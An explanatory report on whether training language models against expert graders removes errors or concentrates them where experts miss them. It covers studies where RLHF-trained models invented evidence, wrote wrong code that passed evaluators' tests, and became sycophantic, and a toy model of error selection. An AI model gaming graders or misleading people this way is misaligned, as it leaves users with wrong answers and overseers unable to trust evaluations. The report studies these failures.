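# Does training AI against expert graders remove errors or move them to what experts miss?

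## The question and the background it needs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a language model's answers, and a training program adjusts the model to produce more of what they approved. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within post-training, the larger stage in which developers turn a program that merely continues text into one that answers questions usefully. RLHF carries over the judges' weaknesses, so if they approve wrong answers that sound right, training rewards those answers. Developers often try to fix this by hiring experts, such as doctors, lawyers, programmers or scientists, as judges. The open question is whether this removes the errors or leaves the ones that experts are worst at seeing.

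### Two ways to approve a wrong answer

A patient on HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor who replied said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is treated with a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3, an early language model, answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. That reply is short, calm and easy to follow, and a reader without medical training has no obvious reason to doubt it.

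Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had four physicians rate the accuracy of GPT-3's answers to 150 questions from the site. For 44% of the answers, most of the physicians' verdicts were "maybe" or worse, which put those answers in the low-accuracy class. Members of the public then judged a sample of answers without knowing who had written them. They called 87% of the low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 81% of the answers written by doctors.

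The study does not show that a confident tone explains the lay readers' approval. Length, sentiment and reading ease did not differ significantly between the groups of answers, although participants found the model's answers easier to understand. The physicians knew that a model had written the answers, and six other physicians who graded blind found no significant difference in accuracy between the model's answers and the doctors'. So the 44% probably partly reflects distrust of AI. Even so, lay readers approved most of the answers that physicians marked down.

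Physicians can err in the same direction. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether those passages supported the answer, and could change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had started out right and the system was wrong, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions where a citation seemed to support the system's answer, compared with 2 of 25 where none did.

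Those numbers are small, and the researchers observed but did not control how well the citations appeared to support the answers, so other features of the questions may explain part of the gap. Neither study trained a model on the verdicts. If a developer did, training on the physicians' verdicts would reward fewer bad medical answers than training on the lay verdicts, but the bad answers it still rewarded would have plausible citations.

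### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, and training changes those probabilities. A grader is any person or model whose verdict on an answer is used as a training reward, either directly or after some processing. An expert grader has professional or advanced training in the subject of the answer, though not necessarily in the exact question. For example, a dermatologist who grades an answer about a very rare tumour still counts as an expert.

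The process starts with verdicts. A grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or gives a single answer a score. Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers use the ones they have to train a reward model, a second model that imitates the graders and can score answers in bulk. For comparisons the usual form is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a number r and sets the probability that graders prefer answer A to answer B at

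P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The formula predicts that graders pick A about 73% of the time if A's number is higher by 1, and about 88% of the time if it is higher by 2. Developers fit the numbers so that these predictions match the choices graders made.

During the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable and low-scoring kinds less so, over many rounds. Nobody checks the answers against the facts at this stage. The graders did any checking earlier, and it affects the policy only through the score. A wrong answer gets the same score as a right one if graders would approve of both equally.

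For some tasks, developers can check answers without a grader, by running a program against a test suite or comparing a sum with a reference answer. In this report, "ground truth" means checks like these that do not depend on the grader. They are rarely possible for clinical advice or legal analysis, and many developers now use rubrics for such open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, and a model called the verifier decides whether an answer meets each of them. Experts often write the criteria. For HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026). *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training on rubrics as increasingly the default for open-ended work. The policy still learns from the experts' judgment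 indirectly, through the verifier's application of their criteria.

### Correctness, approval and the imitation of approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three things that loose talk of "the reward" runs together:

- The oracle reward is what developers really want, such as whether the answer is correct.
- The human reward is the verdict that people give in practice, usually one person working against the clock.
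- The proxy human reward is the automatic score that training uses, for instance from a reward model that imitates those people.

Errors can enter in two ways. Graders may approve wrong answers, and the reward model may misjudge what graders would approve. If a policy exploits only the reward model's mistakes, people tend to reject its answers on sight, so developers have a chance to notice. But answers that exploit the graders' own mistakes look fine to everyone who checks them, quite possibly including the developers.

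Goodhart's law covers both cases. It says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Gehrmann, 2025, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*). Approval may track correctness well among the answers a model gives before training but much less well among the answers that training has selected for approval. Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective" and says that training on it therefore needs regularization, which in practice mostly means a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The penalty limits how much training exploits the graders' mistakes but doesn't correct them.

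A grader's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. Wen and colleagues, like many others, call it the false positive rate. A surface cue is a feature, such as length, confidence or technical vocabulary, that raises approval without making an answer more correct. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. A blind spot is a kind of error that a given grader accepts much more often than other kinds.

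A grader's overall false acceptance rate can be low even if the grader misses most errors of one kind. Suppose a physician accepts 10% of answers with a wrong dose but 60% of answers that rest on an outdated guideline. If 90 of every 100 wrong answers are dosing errors and the other 10 rest on outdated guidelines, the physician accepts 15 of the 100. If outdated guidelines became the majority of errors, the rate would rise above 35%, even though the physician's grading had not changed.

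Wen and colleagues say that the oracle reward typically comes from panels of expert evaluators without time limits. That is sensible for their purpose, which was to show what hurried graders miss, and in their own programming task a program counts as correct only if it passes a full set of tests. But if the expert panel defines the truth, an error that the whole panel misses doesn't count as an error, so the scheme cannot reveal blind spots that experts share. Testing whether expert grading works requires tasks where something other than expert opinion determines the right answer, or where a later and better check overturns that opinion.

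### What hiring an expert changes

A grader can fail for lack of knowledge, time or evidence.

The most obvious advantage of expert graders is knowledge. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians graded answers from four chatbots from late 2024 and found between 21.6% and 43.2% of them problematic, depending on the chatbot. The grading instructions include examples of what a physician would reject. An answer that suggests salty broth during an illness could harm a week-old baby, and an answer about a child's fever is deficient if it doesn't mention that a feverish infant under three months needs emergency care. Lay readers can hardly notice an omission like the second, because nothing in the answer is false and they don't know what it should include.

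Whoever runs the grading decides how much time experts have for each answer. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, which is under two minutes for each question and its cited passages. A specialist may use two minutes better than a layperson would, but experts also cost more per hour, so a fixed budget may buy fewer minutes per answer.

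What experts catch also depends on their access to the evidence. Chanda and colleagues, for good experimental reasons, told participants not to consult colleagues, textbooks or other outside resources, and withheld the names of the sources behind the cited passages. A grader who has only a written question and a written answer is in much the same position. The grader has no patient to examine and no test results beyond those in the text, and often cannot open the paper that the answer cites. Under those conditions, even a professor of medicine cannot tell a real laboratory value from an invented one if both are plausible.

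Hiring expert graders changes only how much the graders know. A developer would pay separately to give them more time per answer or access to records and search tools, and could do the same for non-expert graders.

Some failures don't fit under any of the three headings. The physicians who abandoned correct answers, for example, had just shown that they knew them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar result from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. Ignorance can't be the main reason, because they usually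 rated 82% correctly.

Plain inattention can do the same. In 2024 Google published a paper on its medical model Med-Gemini that included an example of the model's output that mentioned damage to the "basilar ganglia", a nonexistent brain part whose name combines the basal ganglia and the basilar artery. The paper had more than 50 authors, and medical professionals reviewed it before publication, according to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025). A neurologist outside the company caught the mistake. Google calls it a misspelling, which may be all it was, but the reviewers presumably knew the correct name and still missed the error.

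### Removal, concentration and displacement

Suppose a developer replaces lay graders with experts and trains again. Three outcomes are worth keeping apart.

Removal means that better grading reduces errors of every kind. Concentration means that blind-spot errors, the ones experts miss, become a larger share of the remaining errors, even if their number falls. Displacement means that blind-spot errors become more numerous because training turned other outputs into them. The invented figures below show errors per 1,000 answers, inside and outside the experts' blind spot.

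| Graders and outcome | Errors experts usually catch | Errors in the experts' blind spot | Total | Blind-spot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay graders | 200 | 50 | 250 | 20% |
| Experts: removal only | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Experts: removal with concentration | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Experts: displacement | 20 | 90 | 110 | 82% |

Removal and concentration can happen together, as in the third row. That is a good result for a developer, because there are fewer errors of both kinds than under lay grading. But the remaining errors are harder to find, so an expert's spot check protects users less than before. Displacement rules out removal, since one kind of error has grown, but it is easy to mistake for success. In the last row, the total falls by more than half while the errors that experts overlook nearly double. If the same experts audited the result, they would see mostly the 20 errors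 of the kind they can catch.

To establish displacement, a study must show that blind-spot errors rose because training shifted the policy towards them, not just that they rose. This requires comparing policies that differ in their graders and in little else.

Few people dispute that experts catch errors laypeople miss, but they disagree about whether training a model against expert graders removes its errors or shifts them to ones experts miss. On the hopeful view, each error an expert catches leaves one less kind of wrong answer that can win approval, until being right is the easiest way to win it. On the worried view, a model that cannot reliably answer hard questions correctly will still learn to win approval, by making errors that experts miss. Which outcome follows depends largely on whether the model can learn to produce correct answers. Wen and colleagues found that training on approval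 made wrong answers more convincing to graders who had only minutes to judge, but they list as a limitation that they did not vary how capable the graders were.

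## Evidence that training on approval misleads time-limited graders

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test of the worry that training moves errors to what graders miss, and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Earlier researchers had mostly planted the behaviour they wanted to study, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it on deliberately flawed code. Wen and colleagues instead ran what they regarded as a standard RLHF procedure. They then had people judge the resulting answers under a time limit and compared those judgments with known correct answers.

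### Two tasks, three minutes and ten minutes

The researchers needed questions whose answers they could check without asking the evaluators. For reading, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They reduced each question's four answer choices to the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct choices, so the answer key still relies on human judgment. For programming, they used APPS, a collection of algorithm problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected output.

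Both starting models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers first trained them to imitate example arguments and example solutions. Reinforcement learning followed, in three separate settings:

- **Reading, task-specific reward.** The reward model imitated people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions of the same kind. Those people had worked without a time limit.
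- **Reading, general reward.** The reward model imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.
- **Programming.** There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise.

Two findings support using the simple programming reward to stand in for a human grader. In a pilot study, the researchers' evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. In a later check, the two-test reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two evaluators correlated with each other (0.63). The full test suite correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so the verdicts matched the two-test reward more closely than they matched the programs' actual correctness.

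For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round, dropping those who did badly or agreed with whatever the model argued. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python well, and kept 10. Some of those they dropped had submitted verdicts that read like ChatGPT's.

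Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per answer, with the passage on screen. A passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so they could search it but not read it all. Evaluators on the programming task had ten minutes and could write tests and run the program. Correct verdicts paid more than incorrect ones. Reading evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, while programming evaluators earned up to $9 for a confident correct verdict. Evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and they never saw the same question twice.

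### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Setting | Approval | Correctness | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | up 9.4 points | down 1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

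After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators on the reading task did worse than chance. That comparison is slightly unfair to them because "I'm not sure" counted as a rejection, which was an error whenever the model was right.

In the general-reward setting, approval rose by 9.4 points and the evaluators' error rate by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8. Evaluators can err by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, so these figures together imply that, out of every 100 answers, they approved about 9 more wrong ones than before and about the same number of right ones. Nearly all of the improvement a developer would have seen in the approval figures therefore came from wrong answers.

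The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. Reading evaluators used their full three minutes in both cases, while programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% of reading evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one, and 90% of the programmers, so the result was not driven by a few gullible people. With only ten programmers, though, the last of these results is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

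The researchers also ran a control in which they trained the models again with true correctness as the reward (the right choice for reading, or all unit tests passed for programming). They then repeated the human evaluation on 160 of the questions. Correctness went up, while approval rose only a little or even fell. The false acceptance rate rose much less than it had under the approval-based rewards. A reward that is always right is the limiting case of a better grader, so the comparison suggests that the weakness of the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, produced the misleading answers. The reading comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the perfect reward, because that reward ignored the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". The programming comparison is cleaner, and there the evaluators' confidence tracked correctness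 better than before.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect their trained model's wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, but the probe did little better than guessing. A similar existing method can pick out flawed programs with a near-perfect score when researchers have deliberately trained the model to sabotage its code.

### How the errors changed

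The researchers also compared wrong answers from before and after training, along with evaluators' reasons for their verdicts. In the reading task, both models invented evidence. The starting model's evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and evaluators noticed, while the trained model's evidence fit the answer it was defending. One question was about what would happen if funds moved to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up figures for the gain to national economies, and the evaluator agreed, citing those figures as a reason.

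Some of the misleading evidence consisted of real quotations from the passage. Asked whether the creatures in a science-fiction story were robots or aliens, the starting model and the trained model both wrongly said aliens and quoted fragments of the story. The evaluator thought the starting model's fragment proved nothing but accepted the trained model's. Checking that such quotations appear in the passage would not catch this kind of error.

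Training also made the model's arguments more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the error immediately obvious. After training, it mostly kept to one answer. Its faulty reasoning was also harder to spot, because the step that didn't follow was part of a chain of plausible ones.

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, even though those tests weren't used in training. One passed four tests and left the evaluator 100% confident, but it passed only 26.8% of the full suite. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branching. In one pair, the starting model's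 program passed 58.1% of the full suite, while the trained model's passed 32.6%. The starting model's program was laid out clearly enough for evaluators to see which condition it left out. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they relied instead on three tests of their own, all of which it passed.

Finally, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first. Many evaluators began by scanning for code that fails on edge cases, such as code that looks up the item before the first one in a list. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked up the notes that the previous two customers had paid with, without checking that there had been two previous customers, and evaluators rejected it when they saw that line. The trained model's program had no such line and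 passed all five tests that evaluators wrote, and they accepted it, although it was also wrong.

### Why this comes close to displacement

These evaluators usually catch programs that break on edge cases. Training made such programs rarer, but the share of correct programs hardly changed. So most of the programs that no longer broke on edge cases must still have been wrong in ways that a quick scan and a few simple tests don't reveal. This pattern fits training moving errors to where evaluators miss them, rather than removing them.

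The way Wen and colleagues counted false acceptances supports this reading. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 per setting. This rules out concentration, in which training fixes the easy mistakes and leaves the subtle ones untouched, raising the false acceptance rate without making any wrong answer more convincing. On the programming problems in that fixed set, evaluators accepted about 30 of every 100 wrong programs before training and 48 after it, so the wrong programs themselves had changed.

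Still, this evidence falls short of a demonstration. The researchers describe the decline in edge-case bugs through examples and evaluators' comments, but don't count each kind of bug before and after training. They also compare one model with its earlier version. Testing whether expert graders displace errors requires comparing two trained models, one for each kind of grader, and only the control with the perfect reward comes close to that design.

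It is also unclear how much the model had learned about people. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to predict the tests humans write. A simpler explanation is that the reward consisted of two easy tests, evaluators also write easy tests, and a program that passes one set will often pass the other. The distinction matters little to a developer, since evaluators accept the wrong programs either way.

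### What the reading model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious doubts about the reading results. After examining the code, they concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect may come from flaws in the set-up. They had meant to build on the experiment, and at first they reproduced its training results, with reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. They then found that their trained models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that the original team had released answered B 88.5% of the time.

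The code turned out to cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the remaining text was enough to settle each question, and for about 86 to 88% of the stories it was not. The policy therefore had to guess on most questions. In the general-reward setting, its accuracy on these two-option questions was about 52% before training and about 50% afterwards.

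The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the argument, but no part of the story, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, training can do little except make the arguments more convincing.

The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut off the problem description in 30 to 35% of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit could also explain the unreadable programs, because a policy that loses reward when its programs run over the limit may learn to write densely. Chandna and the re-examination's two other authors would still be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the programming effect.

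They then reran the reading task with the general reward, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the whole story. Llama 2 could not process texts of that length, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1, a newer model of similar size. They also had the policy reason before answering, instead of answering first and justifying afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to distinguish quotations that matched the story word for word from those that didn't. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

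An intermediate run by Chandna and colleagues conflicts with their claim that missing text entirely explains the original reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. They kept the new model and the new instructions but again gave the policy shortened stories and the reward model no story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but it no longer fell while the reward rose, which was their criterion for reward hacking. The missing text explains why the policy didn't become more accurate. But something about the new model or the new instructions had already stopped the decline, and the team did not test those two changes separately.

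The re-examination has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They reran only one of the three settings, leaving out the task-specific reward and the programming task, and they changed the base model along with the things they were trying to correct. A single run took eight high-end processors about three days, which strained an academic budget. Most importantly, they recruited no human evaluators, so they showed that accuracy can rise under better conditions but not whether people would accept the 28% of answers that were still wrong more or less readily than before. The false acceptance rate could rise even if the model makes fewer errors.

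### The original team's reply

Chandna and colleagues first posted their findings on the forum LessWrong on 1 December 2025, together with a reply from the original team. The team does not dispute the facts about the code. They say the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because the experiment was meant to show what happens under flawed supervision. Nobody prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such, so in their view the misleading behaviour was still unintended. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long source. They concede that intention is a matter of degree.

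The point about time fairly describes much real grading, but it fits this experiment less well. The evaluators had the passage for three minutes and could look things up, so the reward model stood in for a grader in a worse position than theirs. The task-specific reward model imitated the verdicts of human judges who had not read the full stories either, but who had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine.

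The two sides also differ over disclosure. The re-examination says that the original paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix table does omit the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A careful reader could not have worked out from the table which model received which text.

### What survives

Nobody has challenged the finding that people accepted the trained models' wrong answers much more often than the starting models' wrong answers to the same questions. The models were trained against a reward model or a pair of unit tests, never against the evaluators, yet the effect carried over to them. The re-examination does undermine using the reading figures to estimate how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% was measured in a setup where the policy mostly couldn't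 know the answer and the reward couldn't check it. This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the policy usually saw the whole problem and its reward did reflect whether the program worked, though only on easy cases.

Other experiments make it unlikely that the general pattern was an accident of one code base. In *Machine Bullshit* and three further papers, researchers used different tasks and different judges:

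- *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%, and also raised the frequency of empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other forms of misleading language.
- In a human study in *RLHS* (2025), people's immediate ratings of a model trained with ordinary RLHF showed no significant correlation with how well it had really served them. The ratings did correlate with real benefit for a model whose training feedback took later consequences into account.
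- In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where an AI model was the judge, the reward of the ordinary baseline kept rising while its accuracy declined.
- *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models that used more false information after training to persuade, especially when the listener was harder to persuade.

The last of these gives us reason to doubt that a tougher audience would solve the problem, though people who are hard to persuade aren't necessarily experts.

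The re-examination may be more useful than the experiment it criticises for choosing between lay and expert graders. The corrected run gave the reward model the evidence, without any specialist training, and gave the policy a fair chance of finding the right answer. Together with a newer model and better instructions, these changes turned a slight loss of accuracy into a gain of more than 20 points. This fits the hopeful view, on which training improves accuracy when correct answers are within reach. A developer who hires experts but shows them only a question and a confident answer leaves part of the original flaw in place, because the graders still lack the evidence.

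Wen and colleagues do not show how experts would have changed the results. At one point the paper calls its evaluators "expert human subjects", and the programmers at least had relevant training, the ability to run code and ten minutes per program. They still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs, so some skill in the subject does not guarantee accurate grading. But the evaluators within each group, programmers and readers, had roughly the same background, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The experiment therefore can't show whether a professional programmer might have caught most of the wrong programs, or might have caught the edge-case bugs even faster and missed the same hidden ones.

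### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from a product's users has already misled people, but they consider such feedback importantly different from the annotator verdicts used in standard RLHF. OpenAI had trouble with user feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

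According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

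Before release, the new model did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, but some of the staff who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before launch said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measures. It also promised to block future releases over problems of this kind, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment.

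The episode gives the hopeful view modest support, because experienced testers sensed a problem that ordinary users' approval had hidden. OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who know its rules for model behaviour well, so their expertise was in how a model should behave, not in medicine, law or any other subject that users ask about. Several worried about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. The model also had not been rewarded for satisfying these testers, an advantage that expert graders lose once a developer uses them in training.

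## How a grader's misses decide which errors survive training

When experts' verdicts are the reward, the experts' mistakes also shape what the AI learns. A small mathematical model with invented numbers shows when training reduces the errors that experts miss and when it increases them.

### Keeping what the grader accepts

Suppose a policy writes many answers to a question, a grader accepts some of them, and the developer trains the policy to imitate the accepted ones. If the imitation is perfect, each kind of answer ends up with the share it had among the accepted answers:

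new share = old share × acceptance probability ÷ average acceptance probability

The average covers everything the policy currently writes. A kind of answer therefore spreads when the grader accepts it more often than the policy's average answer, and shrinks when the grader accepts it less often. After n rounds with the same grader, its share is proportional to

starting share × (acceptance probability)ⁿ

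Correctness does not appear in the formula. It helps an answer only by making the grader more likely to accept it.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model leads to a very similar formula. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective gives each answer the probability

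new probability = starting probability × e^(r/β) ÷ Z

where r is the answer's reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reason is that, at the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot bring any gain. That requires r − β ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) to be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives the formula.

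If r is the logarithm of the acceptance probability and β is 1/n, the result matches n rounds of filtering, so weakening the penalty has the same effect as adding rounds. If r is the acceptance probability itself, the result depends on the differences between acceptance probabilities instead of their ratios.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a more general version for any trait of a model's outputs. In one training step, the average level of the trait changes by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. Biologists use the same relation, the Price equation, to describe natural selection. In tests on small language models, the equation closely tracked the measured changes.

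One of those tests shows that even a reward that is always correct can teach a model a bad habit. A model with half a billion parameters answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, the trained versions of the model followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. An expert who never accepted a wrong answer could also reinforce a bad habit if it usually accompanied right answers in training.

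The simple model has no term for new behaviour that the training step itself introduces, so an answer that the policy never gives at the start can never spread. *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting when a training run will start to produce reward hacking, adds such a term to a multiplicative term like the one above. The simple model also keeps acceptance probabilities fixed, whereas experiments with more capable judges measure how these probabilities change during training.

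### One expert, two kinds of question

Suppose a novice and an expert accept answers at these rates:

| Kind of answer | Novice accepts | Expert accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 90% | 95% |
| Obvious error | 60% | 5% |
| Subtle error | 80% | 60% |

The expert is the better grader in every row, but still accepts subtle errors 12 times as often as obvious ones.

Suppose the policy starts with 60% right answers, 30% obvious errors and 10% subtle errors on questions within its ability. After five rounds of filtering, subtle errors make up 8.0% of its answers under the novice grader and 1.6% under the expert.

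On other questions, the policy cannot find the right answer. Suppose 75 of every 100 answers are obvious errors and 25 are subtle ones. The expert accepts about 4 of the 75 and 15 of the 25, so after one round 80% of the policy's answers are subtle errors. Of the next 100 answers, the expert accepts 1 of the 20 obvious errors and 48 of the 80 subtle ones. Subtle errors then make up 98% of the policy's answers, compared with 37% after two rounds under the novice.

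| Questions and training | Right | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Grader's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, at the start | 60% | 30% | 10% | Novice 80%, expert 64.5% |
| Solvable, novice, five rounds | 86.3% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 87.5% |
| Solvable, expert, five rounds | 98.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 94.4% |
| Unsolvable, at the start | 0% | 75% | 25% | Novice 65%, expert 19% |
| Unsolvable, novice, two rounds | 0% | 63% | 37% | 67% |
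| Unsolvable, expert, two rounds | 0% | 2% | 98% | 59% |

On the solvable questions, replacing the novice with the expert makes both kinds of error rarer, but the share of errors that are subtle rises from 58% to practically all. On the unsolvable questions, every answer is wrong whichever grader is used in training, so the expert doesn't remove errors but turns most of the obvious ones into subtle ones. A developer who watched only the expert's approval rate would see it rise from 19% to 59%.

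On unsolvable questions, the expert leaves more subtle errors than the novice, despite accepting fewer of them, because the outcome there depends on how much more often a grader accepts subtle errors than obvious ones. Each round multiplies the ratio of subtle to obvious errors by 12 under the expert and by only 1.33 under the novice. The share of errors that are subtle would also reach 98% under the novice, but only after about 17 rounds.

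This makes later expert review less reliable. The same expert would reject about 75 of every 100 wrong answers to the unsolvable questions from the novice-trained policy, but only 41 of every 100 from the expert-trained one.

A real training set contains both solvable and unsolvable questions. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions are unsolvable, and each kind is treated separately. After five rounds on all of them, roughly 180 subtle errors and 130 obvious ones remain with the novice grader, compared with about 213 subtle errors and almost no obvious ones with the expert. Using the expert therefore reduces the total by nearly a third but increases the subtle errors, which experts tend to miss. With these acceptance rates, the expert leaves more subtle errors than the novice whenever more than about 13% of the questions are unsolvable.

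The penalty formula gives the same pattern. With the acceptance probability as the reward and β at 0.1, subtle errors on solvable questions end at 5.6% under the novice and 0.5% under the expert. On unsolvable questions, they end at 71% under the novice and 99% under the expert.

### What decides the outcome

The example's hopeful and worrying cases differ only in whether the policy can reach a right answer. In the reading task that Chandna and colleagues re-examined, the policy mostly couldn't, because it saw about a tenth of each story.

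Reach can grow during training, though. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied when training teaches a model to bluff in *Honesty Is a Race*. Suppose a developer asks a model whether a Python function is correct. If the model replies that the function has a bug and gives an input on which it fails, a program can check that reply. Tests can't prove a function correct, so training always rewards the reply "correct" without checking it, even when the function has a bug and the reply is a bluff.

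If the bluff earns a reward of b, a working counterexample earns r, and the model's counterexamples work a fraction p of the time, the honest attempt earns more on average when p × r is greater than b. The researchers tested this threshold in seven settings covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. No run above the threshold collapsed into giving mostly unchecked replies.

Just below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether the model improved quickly enough. In one set of logic puzzles, with p × r at 95% of b, four runs became less honest at first and then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest. In a control, honest attempts earned their reward at random, at the average rate the model had achieved at the start, and all four runs collapsed. So a grader who checks answers also rewards the model for getting better at answering correctly. The simple model leaves out this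 benefit because its kinds of answer are fixed, so it is probably too pessimistic about questions that are only slightly too hard.

A policy's ability to produce right answers doesn't help if the expert accepts subtle errors more often than right answers. Suppose an expert accepts 60% of right answers and 70% of subtle errors, perhaps because the right answer contradicts what most specialists learned or comes with many qualifications. Then subtle errors become more common than right answers after 12 rounds, even if the policy starts with 60% right answers and 10% subtle errors.

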